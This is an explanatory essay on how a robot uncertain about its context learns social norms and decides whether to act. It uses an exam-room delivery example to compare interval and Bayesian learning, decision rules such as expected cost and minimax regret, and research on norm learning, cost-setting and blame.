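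The robot at the door could make the same mistake. Suppose an exam has just ended and the students start to talk, but the robot still believes the exam is in progress. It would treat their talking as evidence that people may talk in exams. On later visits, it would be more confident about its exam norms because it had seen more, but less likely to keep silent.

One remedy is to treat an observation as partly uncommitted when the agent is unsure of the context. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to being in the library when it hears someone talk, the observation could count as [0.5, 1] instead of [1, 1]. In the calculation above, the final interval would then be about [0.36, 0.78], which is wider and contains 0.42.

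Another remedy is to settle the context before learning norms. Ayub and Wagner had a person confirm each location to their robot, Pepper, before it asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what it was permitted to do there. But Pepper gave single answers too much weight. One yes set an interval to [1, 1] and one no set it to [0, 0], leaving no uncertainty. When the experimenter said quiet talking was not allowed in one library but was allowed in a second, the interval went from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The algorithm with a small p₂ would have kept the interval close to [0, 1] after either answer.

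### How widely a norm applies

Besides assigning each observation to a context, a robot may need to work out whether a norm applies beyond the contexts in which it has seen people enforce it. For example, if it has seen someone hush a talker on four occasions, all during exams, the norm of silence may apply only during exams or throughout the college.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) studied how people answer a similar question about groups. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. Most of the adults saw the inhabitants divided into two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a certain item, such as a ribbon. A video then picked out four wearers from one group and labelled each as breaking a rule. That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the population, depending on the condition.

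The smaller the group, the more often people confined the rule to it. When the four rule-breakers came from a group that made up 20% of the population, only 28% of judgments extended the rule to a ribbon wearer from the other group, compared with 39% when the group made up 50% and 48% when it made up 80%. This makes sense because if the rule applied to everyone, four rule-breakers chosen at random would be unlikely to all come from a small minority.

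Partington and colleagues compared these judgments with a Bayesian model that has two hypotheses: a narrow rule for the sampled group and a wide rule for everyone. The probability of the evidence under each hypothesis is

P(D | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

where n is the number of violations and size(h) is the share of the population that the rule covers. With four violations from a group of 20%, the narrow rule makes the evidence 5⁴ = 625 times as likely as the wide rule does. With a group of 80%, the factor is only 1.25⁴ = 2.4. If both rules start out equally probable, the wide rule ends up with a probability below 1% in the first case and 29% in the second.

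People chose the wide rule much more often than that. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. But if we treat the share of judgments as a probability, no single prior fits both results. The prior would have to be about 0.996 to fit the result for the 20% group and about 0.69 for the 80% group. People responded to group size in the direction the model predicts, but far more weakly. They may not have treated the four examples as random draws, since the experimenter had obviously chosen them.

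A second study tested 120 children aged 5 to 8 with groups of 20% and 80%. The 7- and 8-year-olds confined the rule to the sampled group in 33% of usable trials when the group was small and 18% when it was large. The 5- and 6-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions (62% and 58%).

The model can be applied to contexts instead of groups, but it has to allow for labelling errors if the robot cannot reliably identify its context. Participants in the studies could see which group each rule-breaker belonged to, so they did not have this problem. Exams account for 2% of the robot's visits, so four reprimands that all occurred in exams would favour an exam-only norm by a factor of 50⁴, or about six million. But if the robot wrongly records one of the four as occurring in a break, and the model makes no allowance for errors, that record has a probability of zero under the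 exam-only hypothesis, and the robot rules out the correct answer.

### Combining the two doubts

At the door, the robot has a belief of 0.10 that it is looking at an exam. It also has an interval for the norm "silence is required" in each context: [0.9, 1] in an exam and [0, 0.3] in a break. To get an overall interval, it weights each bound by the probability of the context:

Lower bound: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.09

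Upper bound: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.37

The overall interval is [0.09, 0.37]. With the timetable entry that raised the belief in an exam to 0.98, it would be [0.88, 0.99].

The overall interval is 0.28 wide. Of that width, 0.27 comes from the limited evidence about breaks and only 0.01 from the evidence about exams. Doubt about the context moves the interval but does not widen it. If an exam and a break were equally likely, the robot would be as unsure of the context as possible, yet the interval would narrow to [0.45, 0.65].

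Uncertainty about the context widens the interval only if the robot is also unsure of the context's probability. Suppose the robot knows only that the probability of an exam is between 0.05 and 0.20. The interval then runs from 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.44.

A robot should therefore store its belief over contexts separately from the interval for each context, and combine them only when it needs to. The combined interval [0.09, 0.37] doesn't describe any actual room, since silence is almost certainly required in an exam and probably not required in a break. Keeping them separate also helps the robot work out what it needs to learn. Checking the timetable would reduce its doubt about the context, while more experience of breaks would narrow the interval for breaks.

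### Intervals or single probabilities

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A robot that has never seen a library might give a probability of 0.5 that talking is allowed there, and so might a robot that has found a thousand library users evenly divided on the question. With intervals, the first robot stores [0, 1] and the second stores something close to [0.5, 0.5]. The first robot can learn far more than the second from a few minutes of watching. Sarathy and colleagues add that Dempster-Shafer theory needs no prior, which helps when a robot enters a community its designers know nothing about.

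A Bayesian robot doesn't have to store a single number either. It can keep a probability distribution over the share of people who accept the norm. If it starts with every share equally likely and hears 4 yeses in 10 answers, it can be 95% sure that the share is between about 0.17 and 0.69. After 42 yeses in 100 answers, the range is about 0.33 to 0.52. These widths follow from the data and the prior, whereas those in Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm also depend on an arbitrary weight, p₂. Doubling p₂ to 0.02 would cut the width after 100 answers from 0.37 to 0.13, even though the robot would have learned nothing more.

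A Bayesian model can also treat the context of each observation as unknown and infer it along with the norms. Suppose the agent at the threshold thinks the library and the boardroom equally likely, and expects to hear talking 42% of the time in the library and all the time in the boardroom. When it hears someone talk, the probability it assigns to being in the library should fall from 0.50 to 0.30. The talking is evidence that the agent has reached the boardroom, so the agent should give it less weight when learning the library's norms.

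Designers still have to choose a prior. Partington and colleagues point out that when every violation comes from one group, a learner with equal priors will always favour the narrow rule, because it is the smaller hypothesis that fits the evidence. A robot built this way would tend to conclude that each norm applies only in the context where the robot first encountered it. Its designers would have to give it some preference for wider rules, but the studies do not give a figure for how strong that preference should be.

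The Bayesian approach seems better for learning when the context is uncertain, because it can represent the uncertainty that misled the second agent. Intervals are still convenient for storing norms for which the robot has little evidence. The robot can also combine the two approaches by running the Bayesian calculation with several reasonable priors and storing the lowest and highest results as an interval.

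### Learning from penalties

Current AI models can also infer norms without explicit belief calculations, by watching what happens and describing the rule in words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well they do this in *NormGym*. A model controls a newcomer to a simulated café, shop or similar place who has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other agents are subject to a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as a zone that nobody may enter or a queue that must bend in a certain way. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone marks that agent for one step.

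The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and writes down its current belief as it goes. The researchers then keep the final belief unchanged and test it in new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. Claude Opus 5 finished its errand without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and the best result for each norm averaged 88%. The tasks are therefore solvable, but this average overstates how well a typical person does.

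The stronger models improved their beliefs quickly in the first 50 steps and then made little progress, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. They learned most from their own penalties, less from other agents' penalties, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after receiving a penalty for its own move. Human participants reported that they relied mainly on watching others, or on a mixture of watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

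Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to choose permitted actions and judge others' actions. This raised its score on unfamiliar norms from 0% to only 13.7%, and the model still hardly revised its beliefs after watching other agents. A robot with this weakness might watch dozens of silent exams and still have to interrupt one to learn that interrupting is not allowed.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and learn too much from others. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a newcomer model that discusses difficult questions with two other models. Those two share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise reply "No response." Some of these models also have personal habits that nobody enforces. The newcomers copied the habits along with the norm. In one case the norm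 required a single symbol, but the newcomer's software inferred a rule that also required a second symbol and two made-up or irrelevant words.

The copying continued when it became a disadvantage. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and compliance fell by more than 50% with Gemma 4 31B, previously the strongest model at inferring the norms. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier experiments found that they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

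Li and colleagues found less of this problem. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm. This test was easier because the model had already mastered the norms. The penalties were also clearer, since a red X appears right after the forbidden move, while a refusal to answer doesn't show what was wrong with a message. An invigilator's frown at someone who has just spoken is more like the red X.

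NormGym does not include the uncertainty about context that misled the second agent. Each episode has one fixed norm, so the newcomer never has to work out which of several norm sets a penalty belongs to. A robot that sees someone hush a talker in a doorway may have to infer both the norm and the context. The scores therefore probably overstate how well these models would learn norms in a room that alternates between breaks and exams.

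## Choosing an action when several norm sets may apply

The robot at the door must now decide whether to speak its message. It assigns a probability of 0.10 to an exam being in progress, but whether a 10% risk of a mistake is acceptable depends on how bad the mistake would be. The robot therefore also needs a violation cost for speaking during an exam and a cost for withholding the message during a break.

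### What each mistake costs

| | Exam | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Speak | 50 | 0 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 4 |

The units are arbitrary, and finding such numbers is a separate problem. Here, interrupting an exam is 12.5 times as bad as withholding the message in a break. The 4 is the penalty for a failed delivery. For now the robot has only these two options, though others exist, such as showing the message as text.

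### Five rules

One rule is to follow the norm set for the most likely context. The probability of a break is 0.90, so the robot follows the norm set for breaks and speaks.

Another rule is to obey every norm whose probability exceeds 0.5. The norm of silence has a probability of 0.10, so the robot speaks under this rule too. The two rules can lead to different actions when there are more than two contexts. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.40 to a break, 0.30 to an exam and 0.30 to a lecture, and that exams and lectures both require silence. A robot that follows the most likely context speaks, while one that considers each norm separately gives silence a probability of 0.60 and stays quiet. Considering each norm separately is more sensible here, since the right action depends only on whether silence is required, whatever the reason.

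A robot can also choose the action with the lowest expected cost. It multiplies the cost of an action in each context by the probability of that context and adds up the results:

Speak: 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0 = 5

Stay silent: 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 4 = 3.6

It therefore stays silent, although it is 90% sure that speaking would be fine.

Under the sampling rule, the robot picks a context at random, according to the probability it assigns to each, and acts as if it were certain of that context, so it speaks 90% of the time.

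Under minimax regret, the robot picks the action whose largest regret across the possible contexts is smallest, without using probabilities. An action's regret in a context is its loss minus the loss of the best action there. Speaking has a regret of 50 in an exam and 0 in a break, and silence has a regret of 0 in an exam and 4 in a break, so the robot stays silent.

| Rule | What the robot does | Average cost per silent room |
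|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest context | Speaks | 5 |
| Obey norms with a probability above 0.5 | Speaks | 5 |
| Lowest expected cost | Stays silent | 3.6 |
| Sample a context | Speaks 90% of the time | 4.86 |
| Minimax regret | Stays silent | 3.6 |

Across the roughly 196 silent rooms in 1,000 visits, the total cost is about 980 for speaking every time, 950 for sampling, and 710 for staying silent. If the belief and the costs are right, no rule can have a lower average cost than the expected-cost rule. Minimax regret matches it here only because the belief is high enough. At a belief of 0.02, a robot using minimax regret would still stay silent, with an expected cost of 3.92, although the expected cost of speaking would be only 1.

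### The switching threshold

The better choice changes at the belief b where both actions have the same expected cost:

50b = 4(1 − b), so b = 4 / (50 + 4) ≈ 0.074

This is the switching threshold. Above it the robot should stay silent, and below it the robot should speak. For any two actions and two contexts, let L be the extra cost of the bolder action in the stricter context, and M the extra cost of the more cautious action in the laxer one. If both are positive, then

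threshold = M / (L + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to M, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the robot should follow the norms of the most likely context. Doing so is also harmless whenever the robot is nearly certain of its context. At the door, the robot would no longer stay silent if the penalty for interrupting an exam were below 36, so the decision is fairly close.

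An observation changes the robot's decision only if it moves the probability of an exam across the threshold. Before looking in, the robot gives an exam a probability of 0.02, so it should speak. Seeing a silent room raises this to 0.10, which crosses the threshold and changes the decision. Hearing people talk would have lowered it to about 0.0005, and the robot would have spoken as planned. A timetable entry that raised it from 0.10 to 0.98 would make the robot more certain but would not change its action.

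With more actions or contexts, there may be no single threshold, and the robot has to compare the expected loss of each option. When actions depend on each other, it should compare whole plans. For example, entering the room quietly might be only a minor breach during an exam, but it achieves nothing if the robot then decides not to speak.

A robot with little computing power can still use thresholds to decide which norms to obey if its designers calculate a separate threshold for each norm, M / (L + M). For a single norm, this gives the same choices as minimizing expected cost. The second rule is flawed because it uses a threshold of 0.5 for every norm, however serious.

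### Wrong beliefs and wide intervals

Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost is easy to defend when the probabilities are well calibrated, but it can fail badly when they are not. Suppose a robot estimates a 5% chance of an exam in rooms where the true figure is 10%. It calculates an expected cost of 2.5 for speaking and 3.8 for silence, so it speaks. The true expected costs are 5 for speaking and 3.6 for silence, so speaking is worse by an average of 1.4.

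A robot that reports 30% in the same rooms is further from the truth, but it loses nothing because it stays silent, which is the right choice. The expected calibration error would still rank this robot as the worse of the two. For choosing an action, calibration matters most near the threshold, where it is hard to check. If engineers follow up 200 silent rooms and find exams in 20 of them, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.066 to 0.15, which includes 0.074.

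A temperature correction fitted in the wrong conditions can also move a belief across the threshold. The temperature of 0.5 that Ferdous fitted on clear pictures would change the robot's odds from 1:9 to 1:81, a probability of 0.012, and the robot would speak.

The robot may have an interval instead of a single probability. Combining its doubt about the context with its doubt about the norms gave an interval of [0.09, 0.37] for the norm of silence. If we read the 50 as the penalty for speaking where that norm applies and the 4 as the penalty for silence where it does not, silence is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.074. The whole interval is above that threshold, so the robot can choose silence without narrowing the interval first.

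If the robot knows only that the probability of an exam is between 0.05 and 0.20, the interval becomes [0.045, 0.44], which contains the threshold. At the lower end, the expected loss is 2.25 for speaking and 3.82 for silence. At the upper end, it is 22 for speaking and 2.24 for silence, so the interval doesn't determine which action is better. The evidence doesn't justify using the midpoint to decide. The robot can look for more evidence, or it can apply minimax regret to the interval. Silence is at most about 1.6 worse than speaking, while speaking can be almost 20 worse than silence, so minimax regret favours silence.

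### Choosing without probabilities

Minimax regret is most useful when a robot has no probabilities it can trust. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) applies it to plans with many steps. A Markov decision process is a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions, each with a penalty and a set of probabilities for what happens next. In an uncertain Markov decision process, the designers can list several possible models but don't know which is true. The regret of a policy under one of these models is its expected total penalty minus that of the best policy for that model. The planner looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models.

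Robust planning more commonly minimises the worst total cost, which Rigter and colleagues criticise as too conservative. The two approaches agree at the door, because the best action costs nothing in either context. They can differ if the robot has to do some damage whatever it chooses. Suppose it must drive through the room. During an exam, the noise of its motors has a cost of 60 if it drives fast and 58 if it drives slowly. During a break, driving fast costs nothing, while driving slowly blocks the aisle at a cost of 10. A robot that minimises the worst cost drives slowly, because 58 is less than 60. A robot that uses minimax regret drives fast, because that is at most 2 worse than driving slowly, whereas driving slowly can be 10 worse than driving fast.

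Minimax regret may also require the robot to choose at random. Rigter and colleagues note that a policy generally has to randomise to hedge between possibilities. If the robot at the door speaks with probability 4/54, about 0.074, its expected regret is 3.70 in both contexts, slightly below the worst-case regret of 4 if it always stays silent. But it would then interrupt about one exam in 14, and few designers would want to tell the invigilator that it did so at random in order to reduce worst-case expected regret by 0.30.

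When a plan has several steps, the largest possible regret depends on whether the context can change between them. Suppose a robot plans to wait for a minute and then speak. Waiting has a regret of 1 if the room is on a break, and speaking has a regret of 50 if an exam is under way. Only one of these contexts is real, so the largest possible regret is 50. A planner that allows a different context at each step calculates 51, because it assumes a break while the robot waits and an exam while it speaks. Rigter and colleagues can compute the best policy exactly if the uncertainty at each step is independent of the other steps, but exact planning is intractable when the steps are linked, as they are here. Their approximation lets the worst case change only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

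Minimax regret has been recommended for fields such as medicine, where regulators have to examine a policy before anyone uses it. A college that wants to approve a robot's behaviour in advance is in a similar position.

However, the rule is very sensitive to which contexts are listed. Suppose the designers add an emergency in which the people in the room urgently need the message and silence causes a loss of 1,000. The largest regret of silence is now 1,000 and that of speaking is still 50, so the robot speaks in every silent room. It does so even if the chance of such an emergency is one in a million, which would add only 0.001 to the expected loss from silence. Designers who use minimax regret therefore still have to judge probabilities when they decide which contexts to list.

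### Many uncertain norms at once

The door involves one norm, but a community may have dozens, and a newcomer may be unsure about each of them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated agents in this position. Their starting point is a Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world and each collects its own reward R. They represent a norm ν as a function of an agent's history h, the record of its states and actions so far, which equals 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has complied. An agent gives each possible norm set N a probability P(N | h) and each norm a violation cost C(ν). It then maximises a reduced reward:

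R′ = R − Σ_N P(N | h) Σ_{ν in N} C(ν) ν(h)

The double sum is the expected violation cost. At the door, if delivering the message is worth 4 in a break and nothing in an exam, speaking has an expected reward of 3.6 and an expected violation cost of 5. Its reduced reward is therefore −1.4, compared with 0 for silence. The difference is the same as in the cost table, so the robot again stays silent.

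The simulations had 68 candidate norms, which can form 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoided summing over all of them in two ways. With thresholding, an agent obeys every norm whose probability is at least 0.95. With sampling, it draws a norm set according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again.

The penalties for violating norms add up, so an agent can compute the sum by multiplying each norm's penalty by the probability that the norm is in force, which takes only 68 terms. It is harder to estimate those probabilities when norms overlap, and to plan for obligations that take many steps to fulfil. The simulated agents normally sought reward while avoiding prohibited actions, but when an obligation came due they switched to a separate plan for fulfilling it. This kind of planner needs a yes or no on whether the obligation holds, which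 either thresholding or sampling can provide.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that thresholding may suit norms whose violation causes a large loss, because its results vary less than those of sampling. But a threshold of 0.95 would be far too high for the robot at the door, because large losses from violations call for a low threshold. At a belief of 0.94, the robot would still speak, with an expected loss of 47, compared with 0.24 for silence. A threshold of 0.95 is more reasonable in the simulated world, where the loss from violating a prohibition is 1 and an apple is worth 1. An agent that had to give up an apple permanently to comply would benefit from complying only if it was almost certain of the norm.

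### What the simulations found

The agents lived in a small world with orchards and a river, and earned reward by eating apples. Apples grew back more slowly if agents had picked an orchard nearly bare or let the river become polluted. Some agents had roles, such as cleaner or farmer. One norm prohibited taking apples from another agent's territory, and another obliged cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps once pollution exceeded 30%. A learner gave each candidate norm an initial probability of 0.05, assumed that all the other agents knew and followed the norms, and updated each probability separately by Bayes' rule.

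In the first experiment, one learner using thresholding watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. After 300 steps the learner had adopted 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it adopted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine imaginary ones. Some imaginary norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, so nobody ever moved while it was very dirty, and learners concluded that moving was prohibited then. The high threshold did little to prevent such errors because the learner had become overconfident in the wrong norms.

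The learner made the opposite error with an obligation for farmers to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence against the norm, so it gave the norm an average probability of only 0.4.

Groups that followed the five norms gathered more total reward than groups without them, and fewer of their orchards dried up. This is evidence that good norms benefit a group, but it doesn't show which decision rule an agent should use when it is unsure of the norms.

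The next experiment used sampling. Six agents lived for a limited time, and a novice replaced each one that died. Prohibitions survived from one generation to the next even when agents lived for just 50 steps, but obligations often disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each role had only two agents, so novices had few chances to see its obligations fulfilled. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also suspect that sampling contributed to the loss. An agent on its way to the river might draw a new norm set without the obligation to clean and go back to eating apples. Other agents would then see less cleaning and become less sure of the norm.

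If a robot is 80% sure that an obligation applies, and it independently samples its context three times while fulfilling that obligation, all three samples will include the obligation only 51% of the time (0.8³). A robot that samples its context should therefore keep the one it has drawn until it finishes the task.

Sampling can also create norms. In a final experiment, three learners started with no norms in force and sampled norms every 15 steps. They often came to agree on norms because each treated the others' tentative compliance as evidence that a norm existed. Many were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Several delivery robots in one college could mislead each other in the same way if each drew its norms at random and learned from what the others did.

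Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not compare thresholding with sampling in the same experiment, or compare either with choosing by the full expected cost, so their simulations don't show how much worse an agent does with one of these substitutes. Sampling is easiest to justify where violations do little harm and the agent learns from the consequences. They point out that it encourages exploration, and an agent that always obeys a doubtful norm may never find out that the norm does not exist. At the door, exploring would do too much harm, because the robot would speak in 90% of the exams it cannot tell from breaks.

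The NormGym benchmark has a similar structure. Li and colleagues treat the norm as part of the state that a newcomer cannot observe, and subtract a penalty from the newcomer's reward each time it violates the norm. An ideal newcomer would weigh several possible norms by their probability. The AI models instead relied on one written belief, which resembles following the most likely context. Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals and GPT-5.6 Sol 86.3%, but each completed a far smaller share of episodes without a violation. Both models usually continued the errand even when their belief was wrong or incomplete. However, the benchmark gave no credit for holding back, because an episode counted as a success only if the newcomer also finished its errand.

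### Computing limits

Comparing two actions in two contexts takes a few multiplications. The calculation grows quickly when a robot plans further ahead, because each action can change both the world and what the robot will perceive next. Roboticists model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot see the true state and so chooses actions based on its belief about that state.

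Solving a partially observable Markov decision process exactly is intractable for all but small problems. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes an early example, the nursing home assistant robot Pearl, which kept separate probability distributions for variables such as location and status instead of one distribution over every combination of them.

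The same shortcut has a drawback for norms. Suppose a robot stores a probability of 0.10 each for the norm of silence and a ban on phones, and treats the two as independent. It would calculate only a 1% chance that both apply, although they apply together in every exam at this college. This error is harmless if the robot only adds up the expected penalties for separate violations, but it matters when the robot learns, because seeing a student put a phone away should make the robot more confident that it must be silent.

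### When the belief wavers

A robot whose belief stays close to the threshold can keep switching between actions. If its belief alternates between 0.06 and 0.09 with successive readings, it may begin to speak, break off and begin again. It then disturbs the exam and still fails to deliver the message, which is worse than either action by itself.

In *A Deep Learning Approach To Multi-Context Socially-Aware Navigation* (2021), Banisetty, Rajamohan and colleagues used a neural network on a wheeled Pioneer robot to estimate the probability that each camera image showed a hallway, an art gallery, a vending machine or something else. The predictions flickered from frame to frame, so the researchers smoothed them with a rolling average.

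When the threshold is low, averaging delays the robot's return to speech more than its switch to silence. Suppose the robot at the door averages its last ten readings. If an exam begins and the readings jump from 0.02 to 0.90, the average reaches 0.108 after one new reading, and the robot falls silent. When the exam ends and the readings drop back to 0.02, the average stays above the 0.074 threshold until all ten old readings have gone. This delay is acceptable because speaking during an exam is worse than staying silent unnecessarily. The drawback is that a single false alarm can silence the robot for ten readings.

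Another remedy is to use two thresholds. The robot might start speaking only if its belief is below 0.05 and stop only if it rises above 0.10, so fluctuations between the two have no effect.

Banisetty and colleagues found that their robot's classification was briefly unclear when people standing in a circle formed a queue. They argue that an error lasting a fraction of a second should not affect the robot's overall behaviour. This is reasonable for steering, because the robot can correct its course a moment later, but less so for speech, since a robot can't take back a sentence it has spoken in an exam.

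### Physical robots

No published experiment seems to have tested a physical robot that weighs norm sets by how probable they are and how serious violating them would be. Ayub and Wagner had the robot Pepper learn an interval for each norm, but left using those intervals to choose actions to future work. Three other studies each include part of the problem.

The robot that Banisetty and colleagues built comes closest to switching norm sets. It recognised the context and then selected the matching objectives for its route. In a hallway it kept to the right and respected people's personal space, and in a gallery it avoided passing between a visitor and a picture. The classifier correctly identified the context in 58 of 60 photographs from the campus. When it recognised none of the known contexts, the robot used ordinary safe navigation. It in effect followed the most likely context, because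 it used its probabilities to pick one without weighing the consequences of a mistake.

The robot in Bohus and Horvitz's *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations* (2014) gave directions to passers-by and forecast whether a person was about to end the conversation. When the forecast was uncertain, the robot paused or said "um", which gave it time for more sensing and let the person know that it was unsure. The forecast concerned one person's engagement, and the only norms involved were those of ordinary politeness.

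Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, studied a decision much like the one at the door. Their robot needed help from a person who alternated between building wooden structures and taking breaks, and it had to choose when to interrupt. While the robot waited at an observation point, a classifier labelled the person as interruptible or not twice a second. An early version of the classifier often switched labels when the scene had hardly changed. The researchers improved it and had the robot approach only after 2.5 seconds of unbroken "interruptible" labels. This rule requires extra evidence for approaching, the riskier action, but not for waiting, so its effect is similar to that of a low switching threshold.

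The study compared this robot with one that interrupted at random times and one controlled by a hidden human operator, with 14 participants in each group. When the person was building, the classifier robot waited 46 seconds on average, compared with 17 for the random robot and 176 for the operator. When the person was idle, the averages were 10, 19 and 3 seconds respectively. Participants found the classifier robot more considerate than the random one, but its timing was much closer to the random robot's than to the operator's. 32% of its interruptions came during a build, compared with 41% for the random robot and 4% for the operator.

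In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two operators received the same instructions and watched the same kind of video. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes did so as the person was finishing, and about 9% of that operator's interruptions came during a build. Both could see fairly well what the participant was doing, so they probably differed less in their beliefs about it than in how bad they thought it was to interrupt a little too early.

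## Setting and comparing the costs of mistakes

The robot at the door stays silent because its designers set the cost of interrupting an exam at 50 and the cost of withholding the message during a break at 4. The robot can't infer these numbers from the scene, so people have to supply them, either directly or through their reactions. A modest change in the numbers can reverse the robot's choice.

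### Where the numbers come from

Designers can choose the penalties for mistakes themselves. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) does this for harm that a machine causes as a by-product of its task. In one simulation, an agent pushes a box to a goal as fast as it can, and its model leaves out the fact that the box dirties certain surfaces, such as a rug. The penalty is 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one. In another simulation, a car that speeds through a puddle incurs a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 if not. Two levels are easy to apply, but the simulations don't test whether splashing a pedestrian is twice as bad as splashing an empty pavement.

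Ratings by ordinary people usually only rank mistakes, but the robot needs to know how many times worse one mistake is than another. If speaking in an exam scores 1 out of 5 for appropriateness and silence in a break scores 3, the first is clearly worse, but it could be twice as bad or fifty times as bad. Questions about risk are more informative. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), a book about how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, describes the usual way to measure such differences. If an option is exactly as good as an even chance of a better one or a worse one, its value is halfway between theirs. The college could ask invigilators how probable an exam would have to be before they wanted the robot to keep quiet. An answer of b implies that the exam mistake is (1 − b)/b times as bad as the break mistake, so "one in ten" means nine times as bad and "one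 in fifty" means 49 times. Small probabilities are hard to judge, so the answers would probably vary a good deal.

A robot can also learn penalties from feedback. The agent in Saisubramanian and colleagues' simulations collects reactions to its actions, fits a model that predicts the penalty in situations it has not met, and plans again with the predicted penalties. The kinds of feedback they compared differ in how much they convey:

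- Someone states the exact penalty for actions the agent picks at random.
- Someone approves or rejects such actions.
- Someone watches the agent and corrects it.
- Someone demonstrates the task, and the agent treats every departure from the demonstration as harmful.

The agent learns how bad an action is only from stated penalties. With the other kinds of feedback, it assigns zero to acceptable actions and one fixed penalty to the rest. It therefore treats mild and severe harms as equally bad if a strict reviewer rejects both, and treats mild harms as acceptable if a lenient reviewer rejects only severe ones. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Stated penalties and strict approval reduced the side effects substantially after 500 queries, while demonstrations sometimes failed because they showed too few situations.

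This loss of information would change the robot's decision at the door. If staff reject both speaking in an exam and silence in a break, and the robot gives both mistakes the same penalty, its switching threshold rises from 0.074 to 0.5 and it speaks. A robot can learn from approval which actions are mistakes, but it needs another source of information to compare how serious they are.

A few costs can be taken from law. A fine or an award of damages puts a price on a breach, though the amount may reflect intent and the need to deter others as well as the harm. Other laws forbid an act outright and give no figure. The college's own penalties can also mislead, though they may seem a closer guide. A college might cancel the results of a candidate who talks because talking may be cheating, but that penalty would overstate the cost of a robot delivering a message, which only causes a disturbance.

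### Blame for acting and for failing to act

Blame might be another way to measure how bad a mistake is. Measuring it also tests the assumption that people forgive a robot for doing nothing. Most of the experiments use a dilemma set in a coal mine, where a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. A repairman or a repair robot can save the four by an action that kills one other miner, such as switching the train to a side track. Participants read that the agent either acted or did not, then use a slider to rate how much blame it deserves, from none to the most possible.

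*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three such experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants recruited online. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) analyses answers from 503 people in Japan, and then from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. The table gives average blame in the experiments for which these papers report all four figures.

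| Experiment | Human acts | Human does not act | Robot acts | Robot does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz, first, mechanical-looking robot | 47.9 | 27.8 | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, text only | 53.0 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Malle and Scheutz, third, mechanical-looking robot | 49.9 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Komatsu and colleagues, first | 38.3 | 22.0 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
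| Komatsu and colleagues, second | 41.2 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 23.7 |

In every row, people blamed the robot more than the human for failing to act. It is less clear whether they blamed the robot more for failing to act than for acting. They blamed it more for failing to act in two of the five rows, both with a picture of a mechanical-looking robot, but more for acting in both of the later experiments.

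The effect is also fragile. In Malle and Scheutz's largest experiment, which the table omits, people blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the mechanical robot. They blamed a humanoid robot with the same written description in much the same pattern as the human. In the first experiment, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot disappeared when participants read that the agent directed the train toward the single miner, rather than that it switched tracks.

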